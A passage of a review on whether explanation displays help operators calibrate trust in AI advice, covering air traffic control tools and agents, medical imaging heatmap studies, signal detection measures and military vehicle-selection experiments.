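Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they came back to supervise an automated agent that detected conflicts and recommended headings. The recommendations were of three kinds:

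- Personal advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group advice came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- Optimised advice ignored controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The researchers combined each kind of advice with three displays. The simplest showed the recommended heading as a line. The second added the solution space diagram, and the third also included text explaining the solution and stating how far apart the aircraft would be at their closest. With two traffic scenarios, this made 18 runs per controller. Controllers could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only those in Sweden could reject the advice outright.

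The kind of advice mattered, but not consistently.

| Site and scenario | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy, A** | 6.6 miles | Optimised |
| **Italy, B** | 7.7 miles | Depended on the display |
| **Sweden, A** | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised |
| **Sweden, B** | 10.5 miles | Personal and group |

The Italian controllers preferred optimised advice to imitations of their own solutions, partly because the imitations were rough. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each person, so they built the personal advice from patterns in only six solutions to each conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how much room they left. This variation may also help explain why controllers in the earlier replay study sometimes rejected their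 own solutions.

The display had no significant main effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. Westin and colleagues had expected controllers to respond better when the display showed more, but they tended to respond worse. The only significant interaction was in the Italian scenario B, where fuller displays raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for personal and optimised advice.

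The researchers think the fuller displays exposed disagreements that the simple line had hidden. The line shows where an aircraft will go, but the controller has to estimate how close it will come to the other aircraft. The diagram makes this distance easier to judge, and the text states it in miles. A controller who likes to leave 10 miles can then see that the software targets 7.

Researchers split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation was to that of the optimised advice. In the Italian scenario B with the fullest display, the closer half typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the more distant half changed it by about 2.6 miles. In the Italian scenario A, the more distant half agreed with the advice more than the closer half did when they saw only the line. With the fullest display, the closer half agreed more, but this difference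 was not significant.

The explanation is plausible, and these results fit it fairly well, but each group had only seven or nine people. Seven measures, three displays, two scenarios and two sites allow 84 comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. The researchers report 11 significant ones, so there is probably a real pattern, but no single comparison is strong evidence for it.

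Even if the explanation is right, the displays may not have helped. Lower acceptance is an improvement only if the advice deserved to be rejected, and Westin and colleagues describe no advice that was deliberately wrong. In the Swedish scenario B, the optimised advice aimed for more than twice the minimum separation. With the fullest display, controllers who preferred something different typically cut the separation by 3.2 miles, which would still leave about 7.3. Both separations were safe, so these controllers were adjusting the plan to their preference rather than correcting a mistake.

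MAHALO therefore shows that controllers can use a clearer display to notice how a recommendation differs from what they would do. Testing whether they can spot errors would have required some recommended headings that led to a loss of separation, or that avoided one conflict by causing another.

### A map of the paths the software tried

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested a different way of showing the alternatives. Their software used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search like the one Groeneveld and colleagues ran on switching plans. It scored each set of flight paths on how long any conflicts lasted, how long the paths were and how many turns they had.

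One display showed only the solution the algorithm chose, with the new route, the order of the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a map of the many paths the algorithm had tried. Green areas marked route changes that kept aircraft more than 7 miles apart, and red areas marked those that did not. A controller could see, for example, that an aircraft should not turn left, or how long it could wait before turning. Where green and red overlapped, an aircraft could pass only if the other changed its route enough.

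Unlike the solution space diagram, this map depends on the algorithm's own search. If the algorithm never tried a good route, the map will not show it in green. A controller can use the map to examine why the algorithm chose one route over the others it tried, but the map is a weaker check on whether the algorithm missed a good one.

The participants were 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Each used both displays in a simulator in Toulouse, with one practice scenario and one measured scenario per display. The researchers estimated mental workload from brain activity, recorded with electrodes on the scalp.

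| Measure | Result with the map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Workload from brain activity** | Lower | 0.034 |
| **Willingness to use the tool** | Higher | 0.048 |
| **Expected effect on own work** | No significant change | 0.620 |

The display had a small effect on workload, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in the measure. Differences between people accounted for most of the rest. The effect is also hard to interpret, because workload could fall whether the display makes advice easier to check or leads people to check it less.

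In interviews, the students generally preferred the map, while the experts ended up favouring the bare solution. The experts worried that the map would clutter the radar screen, hide critical information and draw attention away from other traffic. In the questionnaire, however, the map's effect on willingness did not differ significantly between the groups, although with 21 people the test could easily have missed a difference.

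Cartocci and colleagues do not report testing faulty advice. They also did not measure speed, accuracy or errors, and they acknowledge that they cannot say whether the benefits would improve performance. In interviews, some controllers, especially students, said they began to doubt themselves when the software's solution differed from their own. This doubt is useful if the software is right, but it could also lead a controller to replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

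### When controllers want an explanation

Controllers in several studies wanted explanations mainly when they had time for them. The experts and students in Toulouse thought the map more valuable for training and planning than for live traffic. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes trials in which Spanish controllers appreciated explanations during training but rarely looked at them once they understood the software's approach.

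The Spanish trials included a conflict-resolution tool that listed possible instructions in order of how likely they were to work. Controllers said they would rather see one solution by default and ask for more if needed. They cared most about which aircraft were involved, how long they had, how close the aircraft would get and when the diverted flight could return to its plan. They also wanted to see how a solution would affect the traffic before they approved it. Valle and colleagues concluded that this preview seemed more valuable than an explanation.

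Showing a single default solution saves time, but it fixes controllers' attention on one option, which is the problem Miller raised with recommendations. The Spanish controllers tended to accept a solution they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. That is reasonable as long as they can tell whether it does, and a solution-space display is well suited to helping them check.

The trials also included runs in which the tool malfunctioned while carrying out its own solutions. The controllers noticed every time and took over. This is encouraging, but an outright failure is easier to notice than a heading a few degrees off. The researchers had no comparison group without the display, and they attribute the result to the controllers' training.

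Planners who manage traffic flows a day ahead have more time, yet they did not want many explanations either. They already rely on a EUROCONTROL program that assigns delays to flights. They cannot see how it works, but they trust it because it solves the problem.

Cartocci and colleagues summarise work by Fennedy and colleagues, who found that controllers value explanations most when they have to document a decision or when the software disagrees with them. When it agrees, an explanation is often unnecessary and may add to their workload. A display that offers explanations on request would suit this preference, but a controller who has made the same mistake as the software has no reason to request one.

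### Planning from the same picture

Zou and colleagues built a route planner around the solution space, whereas most software finds a solution in its own way and designers add a display afterwards. From an aircraft's current position, the planner finds all the points the aircraft could reach without a conflict, a sharp turn or too much delay. It then searches for a quick path through a series of these points. The fastest version took 3.69 milliseconds per route on average in a Dutch sector, so a controller could try alternatives without a noticeable wait.

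A display could help controllers check advice by showing the same safe areas that the planner searched. Zou and colleagues also tested a version that trades delay against extra separation. This fits Westin and colleagues' proposal to let controllers set the separation that the software aims for. In MAHALO, this control would probably have removed many of the disagreements about taste and left controllers more attention for real errors.

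However, errors can go unnoticed when the advice and the check use the same picture. The planner assumes that aircraft fly at constant speed on one level and that the paths of all other aircraft are known. If one of those paths is wrong, the planner could recommend an unsafe route and the display could colour it as safe. The participants in the fault experiment had a chance of noticing errors because the radar and the red zones used different data. Zou and colleagues have not yet tested whether controllers find the planner easier to understand.

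### Watching and replaying an agent's choices

Project Bluebird, a British collaboration between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing agents that control simulated traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how instructors grade these agents on exercises from the trainee controllers' course. In August 2025, instructors rated Hawk, an agent that follows rules drawn up with experts, satisfactory in planning, coordination and control but not in safety.

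The reason for that grade also shows a limit of solution-space displays. Hawk always kept aircraft far enough apart, but Carvell and colleagues report that it gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times. Controllers learn to give instructions that stay safe even if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or no further instruction gets through, and a heading can avoid every red zone without meeting that standard.

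In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched Hawk and a second agent, Falcon, which uses optimisation to plan the paths of all aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the others that each agent treated as relevant. It also listed recent instructions and, for Falcon, drew the planned paths.

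The controllers used this to find specific faults. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers thought this was too cautious, since the difference was only 12 knots, which closes the gap by a mile every five minutes. They also could not see why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's full plans were informative but harder to take in.

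The controllers did challenge the agents' choices, but the display did not make them trust the agents more. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and one described growing more negative each time an agent failed to act early. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues did not compare the display with a plain radar screen, on which experienced controllers might have spotted some of the same faults.

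A third agent, Mallard, keeps a record that people can replay. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mallard simulates the next hour of traffic and looks for conflicts. It classifies the earliest one, for example as two aircraft meeting head-on, and tries a ranked list of standard remedies such as a sideways shift or a descent. After each attempt, it simulates the whole sector again to check whether the remedy caused a new conflict. Controllers can move back and forth along a timeline to see each conflict, the remedy Mallard chose and how the plans changed.

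The record lists the steps Mallard actually took, so there is no doubt about whether the explanation matches the model. But Mallard stops at the first plan that is safe for every aircraft. If a sideways shift works, it never tries the descent, so the record can show why the shift was acceptable but not that it was better than descending. Errors in the simulation would also affect both the plan and its replay.

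Kent and colleagues intend the full record for training and for reviews after a session. During live work, controllers would see only the planned paths, the instructions ready to issue and any conflict alerts, and could ask to see the reasoning. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which covers the simulator behind these agents, concludes that showing an assessor every branch of an agent's decisions in real time is neither helpful nor practical. Controllers who reviewed Mallard's logic found it broadly similar to their own, but the researchers have not yet tested either display with them.

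## Do heatmaps and bar plots improve trust calibration?

Few of the air traffic studies mixed wrong recommendations with right ones and counted how many of each the controllers accepted. Researchers have run this kind of test more often on heatmaps, highlighted text and displayed confidence, mostly in medicine and in online experiments with the public. Whether a display looks helpful in these studies depends heavily on what the researchers measured.

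### Ratings, acceptance and signal detection

A trust rating is the easiest measure to collect. People rate their trust in a system, for example from 0 to 100, and researchers compare the rating with how often the system is right. But if an operator rates every recommendation 70, the ratings will match the accuracy of a system that is right 70% of the time, even if the operator cannot spot its mistakes.

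Acceptance rates measure trust calibration more directly. Researchers measure under-reliance by the share of right recommendations people reject, and over-reliance by the share of wrong ones they accept. But people often agree with advice because they had already reached the same conclusion. Some researchers therefore ask people to decide before seeing the advice, and look only at cases where either the first decision or the advice was right, but not both.

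In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right switched to the AI's answer in only 10.0% of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 85.6% of 569 cases. They gave up a correct answer in the other 14.4%, which is no lower than the 10.0%. Although the paper reports that participants followed wrong advice less often than right advice, these two figures look more like a general reluctance to change one's mind than skill at spotting bad advice.

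Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general tendency to accept. Call the share of right recommendations a person accepts H, and the share of wrong ones F. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is 1.04. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means the person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice, and a higher d′ means they tell the two apart better. A negative c means the person tends to accept advice, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

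### An invented case with 100 recommendations

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. People see them either with or without an explanation plot.

| | Without the plot | With the plot |
|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendations accepted** | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| **Wrong recommendations accepted** | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| **d′ (telling them apart)** | 1.29 | 1.12 |
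| **c (tendency to accept)** | −0.39 | −1.08 |
| **Correct decisions** | 80 | 82 |

Without the plot, d′ is 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29. With it, d′ is 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12. For the last row, we assume that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a correct decision and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one. This gives 68 + 12 = 80 correct decisions without the plot and 76 + 6 = 82 with it.

People accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, so accuracy has gone up even though they have become slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. They accept 8 more right recommendations and 6 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.33 times (8/6) as much harm as rejecting a right one, the plot does more harm than good. A doctor who misses bleeding in the brain because the software missed it has probably made a much worse mistake than one who orders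 a needless second scan.

The gain also depends on how often the system is right. If 30 of the 100 recommendations were wrong and people accepted the same shares of correct and wrong recommendations as before, they would make 77.5 correct decisions without the plot and 75.5 with it. The two numbers would be equal if the system were right 75% of the time. An experimenter can therefore make the same plot look helpful or harmful by choosing how many errors to include.

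With only 20 wrong recommendations, a difference of 0.17 in one person's d′ could easily be due to chance. To detect a difference this small, experiments need many participants or many wrong recommendations per participant, and most show each participant very few wrong recommendations.

### Trust and reliance are different things

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct, although researchers often treat them as the same thing. They add that researchers measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. A captain might distrust the airport software but still accept its recommendation to fly to B because no other airport is open. Another captain might trust the software and reject B after hearing that its runway is closed. Counting accepted recommendations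 would give a wrong measure of both captains' trust.

Benk and Sokol's wider objection concerns problems where it isn't settled which question to ask. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm coming. Software correctly identifies the left path as shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the software's reliability perfectly, but perhaps the better decision was to wait or turn back, which the software never considered. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration as a goal for well-defined problems, and most of the experiments that follow use such problems, such as whether a mole is cancerous. Choosing among switching plans on a power grid is less well defined, since operators may disagree about which plan is right.

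*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) shows how much can go wrong even when researchers measure trust carefully. In this preregistered experiment, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For each case, every participant saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency heatmap made with Integrated Gradients. They then rated their trust, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The best tenth of estimators could earn a bonus.

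The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five introductions and one of five sets of cases, which differed in how good the AI's predictions were. One introduction had no examples, others showed confident predictions, unconfident ones or both, and one also included a warning that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could greatly change the AI's output. Only that warning reliably affected how well people's case-by-case trust matched the system's performance, and only in some comparisons. It did not reliably affect answers to a general trust questionnaire. Seeing good or bad examples made no difference. Because every group had the heatmap, the experiment does not test what a heatmap adds.

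Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. This is not very surprising, because participants were not told which predictions were right and so had little to learn from.

The set of 15 cases people happened to receive explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was. The introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues think participants noticed how good the predictions were, but the set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself. A simpler reading is that most people gave ratings of around 70 whatever they saw, so they looked well calibrated if the predictions in their set were about 70% accurate. The ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were also nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93.

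### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure is simpler than a heatmap and often appears beside one. In an early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to guess others' income with the help of an AI. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), displaying the model's confidence helped people match their trust to its performance, but their joint decisions could improve only if they also knew something that could make up for the model's errors. Explanations of single predictions had no noticeable effect on trust calibration.

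Later results on confidence are mixed. Nizri and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which displayed confidence had little effect on trust. The system's claimed accuracy and the accuracy people observed had a larger effect. Nizri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding probabilities to an AI's labels for animal pictures did not significantly improve trust calibration and sometimes made people more sceptical.

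A confidence figure can help only if it is accurate, and often it isn't. For example, a model is overconfident if it rains on only 70 of the 100 days for which it gave a 90% chance of rain. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast rain, and its probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. A standard correction cut this error to less than 1 point.

According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, people also misjudge accurate probabilities, treating small ones as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. By the formula Nizri and colleagues use, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% like about 17%. The researchers therefore tested a version that exaggerates the corrected probabilities to bring the perceived probability closer to the real one.

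In the rain experiment, 150 American online workers each saw 20 forecasts, with 30 people assigned to each of five versions of the system. They said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, then saw whether it had rained and rated their trust. A second experiment used loan applications. In both, people's decisions followed the exaggerated probabilities significantly more closely than those shown in any other version. Correcting the model's overconfidence alone was not enough. Trust ratings did not differ between versions, so measuring only trust would have missed the display's effect on decisions.

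A person who obeyed every forecast would follow the number perfectly but catch none of its errors. Exaggerating the displayed confidence would also be a questionable choice for a control room, because an operator who sees "90%" and later finds that such recommendations are right 80% of the time has good reason to stop believing the display.

### Highlighted words and skin images

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, some displays highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, which is a saliency heatmap over text. People working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's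 answer whether it was right or wrong, much as in the invented case.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group without heatmaps, which Labarta and colleagues' experiment lacked. In the study, 623 people with no medical training tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, once with and once without an AI. The AI classified ten of each participant's pictures correctly and two incorrectly. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, and another also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. Two more groups saw similar images or an explanation from a language model.

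| Change in accuracy with the AI, in percentage points | Prediction and confidence | The same with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| **AI wrong** | −14.6 | −15.3 |
| **All pictures** | +4.8 | +5.5 |

The heatmap slightly increased both the benefit of correct advice and the harm from wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern, but the differences here were less than one point, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the displays. Nearly all of the benefit and harm came from the prediction itself.

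Overall accuracy rose mainly because the AI was right five times out of six. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 62% of the time, the group with heatmaps would have done worse with the AI than without it. For the group that saw only the prediction, the threshold is about 63%.

Xu and colleagues also looked at people they call deferential, who got no picture right when the AI was wrong. This group was less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5% for the others). The researchers conclude that those who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but their definition exaggerates the link because the AI was wrong about only two pictures, and someone who is bad at the task can easily get both wrong without deferring to the AI.

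Explanations sometimes help even when the AI's advice is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, which concerns radiology reports, some people who had been wrong switched to the correct answer after seeing an explanation for an incorrect AI prediction, apparently because the bad explanation made them think again. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* describes the opposite risk, that an explanation leads people to look for signs that fit the model's account, especially when they are short of time. It is hard to predict which effect will be more common in a given task without testing it.

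### Clinicians shown a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal JAMA, tested whether hospital clinicians notice when a heatmap makes no medical sense. The study gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one. Half of the study conditions added heatmaps, and those for the biased model highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

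On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change from the clinicians' own accuracy, in percentage points | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians shown the biased model did about 2 points better with the heatmaps than without, but the difference was not significant. Most of the harm to their performance remained, even though the heatmaps contained a clue that the model was unsound. The students who discovered that a classifier of wolves and huskies relied on snow had an easier task, because they were judging the classifier itself and snow is easy to recognise.

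Later work on heatmaps, with doctors and skin photographs, had a similar result. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians for the three most likely diagnoses in each of 12 cases. Working alone, the physicians ranked the right condition first 11.5% of the time, and with the AI this rose by 21.5 points. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but this display only had the highest average. The heatmap raised the physicians' confidence by about 3 points.

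Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that expertise protects doctors. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers for wrong advice to change. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence for their view. The students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The work appeared in Nature Medicine on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

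### Marking suspected bleeding on brain scans

A trial in emergency medicine, published in The Lancet Digital Health, had a more favourable result: visual annotations helped doctors look for bleeding in the brain (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*). The trial's researchers gave an earlier account in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

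The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers, including trainees and doctors from other fields. Each read the same 50 head scans in three separate sessions: without AI, with a bare prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans, the same share as in the invented case.

Yesil reports an odds ratio of 1.84 for accuracy with correct, annotated AI advice compared with no AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time alone, this would raise the odds from four correct answers per mistake to about 7.4, or 88% accuracy. This is a large improvement, but the ratio excludes cases where the advice was wrong. It also doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from the effect of receiving a correct prediction, which would help many readers even without marks on the scan.

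Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and helped most with difficult scans that showed bleeding. This is evidence that annotations lead people to accept more good advice, but it doesn't show whether they also help people reject bad advice. Readers, especially the less experienced ones, rated annotated advice more useful than a bare prediction. They were not significantly faster with it than when they worked alone, perhaps because they spent time checking the marks.

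The annotations may also be easier to use than an ordinary saliency heatmap, which leaves the reader to guess what the highlighted area means. When an annotation marks a suspected bleed, a trained reader can check that spot for blood.

The trial's other conclusion is that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. But every session had 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, so readers had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. A less accurate AI could reverse the result. The two kinds of mistake were also counted equally, regardless of their consequences for the patient.

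A British test of a different AI tool for head scans shows that much of a gain can come from a change in tendency. Thirty doctors and radiographers read 150 scans alone, then read them again with the tool at least two weeks later. With the tool, they caught more of the critical abnormalities (89.7% instead of 82.8%) but correctly cleared fewer of the normal scans (78.9% instead of 84.5%). If we apply signal detection to the scans themselves, the readers became only slightly better at telling the scans apart (d′ rose from 1.96 to 2.07) but noticeably more willing to call a scan abnormal (c fell from 0.03 to −0.23). That may be a good trade in an emergency department, where a missed bleed does more harm than an extra check.

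### When clinicians accept too little

Greater acceptance of AI advice can be what a group of people needs, even though it looks like a bad sign in the invented case. Clinicians often ignore good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. Participants made their own decisions first, and their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points after they saw the AI's opinion. By the paper's measure, they relied on the AI appropriately well under half the time, and they ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

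Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas more information about the patient did. They attribute the AI predictions' lack of benefit to radiologists giving them too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia from the same faint shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two separate tests with the same result, because the radiologist and the AI would both be wrong if a fold in the skin caused the shadow.

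A heatmap that made such radiologists accept more advice might well raise their accuracy by correcting a general bias against the AI, but a hospital might get the same effect by telling them how often the system has been right. A plot would have to raise d′ to justify the extra space and reading time as a way to catch errors. It could conceivably help with the second error by showing a radiologist that the AI's advice was based on the same doubtful shadow, but this would need a separate test.

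### What clinicians prefer

Developers often choose a display by asking future users which one they like. In one survey, 206 clinicians compared three ways to explain predictions that an intensive-care patient would soon need intubation (a breathing tube and a ventilator). The model used ten measurements over seven hours for each patient, which an ordinary bar plot cannot easily show. The researchers drew the SHAP values as a customised heatmap, a bar chart over time, and a force plot over time, which shows features pushing the risk up or down.

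The clinicians, recruited online, answered questions that tested whether they understood the charts, and rated how usable the charts were. They rated the heatmap highest for clinical usefulness and thought it fitted best with how they work, which is a good reason to test it further. But the survey measured comprehension and opinions, not whether clinicians accepted right predictions and rejected wrong ones. The model was good at ranking patients by risk, and a clear picture of a good model's reasons could easily make people too ready to believe its wrong predictions.

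Sometimes the explanations people prefer also improve their performance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when an AI gave its reasons in words and marked the relevant regions of the skin than when an AI gave no reasons. A follow-up with eye tracking, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reports that such explanations also improved accuracy. The explanations use features that dermatologists already look for, such as an irregular border, so a doctor can check each one against the picture.

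In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations, which compared the image with typical examples, made the sonographers more confident but had no significant effect on their trust or reliance. Some of them did worse with the explanations than without. A supervisor would not discover this from the group's average or by asking the sonographers how confident they felt.

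### The meta-analyses

Single experiments are often too small to detect a modest effect, so some researchers have pooled them. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people with AI advice and explanations did better than people on their own, but that adding explanations to the advice had no effect on performance. Someone who read only the first result could credit the explanations with an improvement that came from the advice.

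*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from classifying images to writing. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose among options, as an operator does with a recommendation. Whether the AI explained its answers or displayed its confidence made no significant difference.

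Some heatmaps may still help some people. The pooled experiments used many kinds of explanation for many tasks, so the benefits of good displays and the harms of bad ones could cancel out in the average. The comparison also uses overall performance. On that measure, the invented plot counts as a success because people who use it make 82 correct decisions, compared with 80 for the system alone. The six extra wrong recommendations they accept would show up only if researchers reported results for right and wrong advice separately.

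## Do richer displays help people reject wrong advice?

A richer display might show an operator the alternatives to a recommendation, the reasons for it, its projected outcome or how uncertain it is. Studies can compare such a display with a bare recommendation to test whether the extra information is worth having, or with a heatmap or bar plot to test whether designers should replace the usual plots. Very few make the second comparison. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between counterfactual ranges and feature importance, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between similar images and heatmaps. Designers who replace a bar plot with a richer display are therefore relying mostly on theory.

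### Choosing between two vehicles

Much of the evidence on wrong advice comes from military research on uninhabited vehicles, such as drones and robot boats. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct several vehicles with help from software that proposed a preferred plan and a backup. Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays. One display added the reasons for the plan, and the fullest also added its projected outcome and the uncertainty about it. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

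People performed better with the fuller displays, and their workload and response times did not rise. According to a review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, their trust in the software increased only when the display showed uncertainty. Each person had only three chances per display to catch a wrong recommendation.

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore, Isabella Gegoff and colleagues in Australia have since run a series of experiments on a simpler task with many more missions. A participant chooses which of two vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the weight given to each criterion changes from mission to mission. A map shows hazards such as thunderstorms and how much each changes a vehicle's figures. The software recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or picks the other.

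When the software is wrong, it has missed a hazard or miscalculated its effect. Suppose travel time has 80% of the weight, and vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 32. A thunderstorm adds 14 minutes to vehicle 1's trip, making it slower than vehicle 2 at 34 minutes. If the software adds only 10 minutes, it gets 30 and recommends vehicle 1. The map gives the correct delay, so a participant can catch the error with any display. The displays differ in how much of the software's working they show.

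| Level of detail | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| **Low** | The three criteria, with taller rows for those with more weight |
| **Medium** | Bars with each vehicle's final figure on each criterion |
| **High** | The hazards the software counted, and how much it added or subtracted for each |

The designs vary a little between experiments. The bars show expected travel time, fuel use and detectability, not feature attributions, and none of the experiments compared the displays with feature-importance bars or heatmaps.

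In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) gave 131 students 100 missions with low detail and 100 with high detail. The software was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label on each recommendation showing whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct decision | Workload (1 to 10) |
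|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low detail, no label** | 85% | 72% | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| **High detail, no label** | 91% | 73% | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| **Low detail, label** | 87% | 72% | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| **High detail, label** | 91% | 73% | 10.7 | 4.2 |

Without the labels, students made about 82 correct choices per 100 missions with low detail and 86.5 with high detail. Nearly all of the improvement came from accepting 4.5 more right recommendations, as students rejected only 0.25 more wrong ones. With high detail, they still accepted about 7 of the 25 wrong recommendations.

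Students in this study accepted more right advice but no more wrong advice, so d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, rose from 1.79 to 2.18. This is a better result than Bansal and colleagues found for highlighted words, which made people accept more of both. But a display can evidently raise d′ without helping people catch more errors.

The same students had chosen correctly in 84% of their practice missions, without any advice. Software with the low-detail display seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate. That comparison is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions and the students were still learning.

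One possible reason students didn't reject more wrong advice is that the fuller display repeats the software's mistakes. In the thunderstorm example, it would draw a shorter bar for vehicle 1, outline it in green and label the vehicle "better". A participant who looked only at the bars would see a consistent case for the wrong vehicle. To find the error, the participant would have to compare the 10 minutes in the display with the 14 on the map.

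### How consistent the result is

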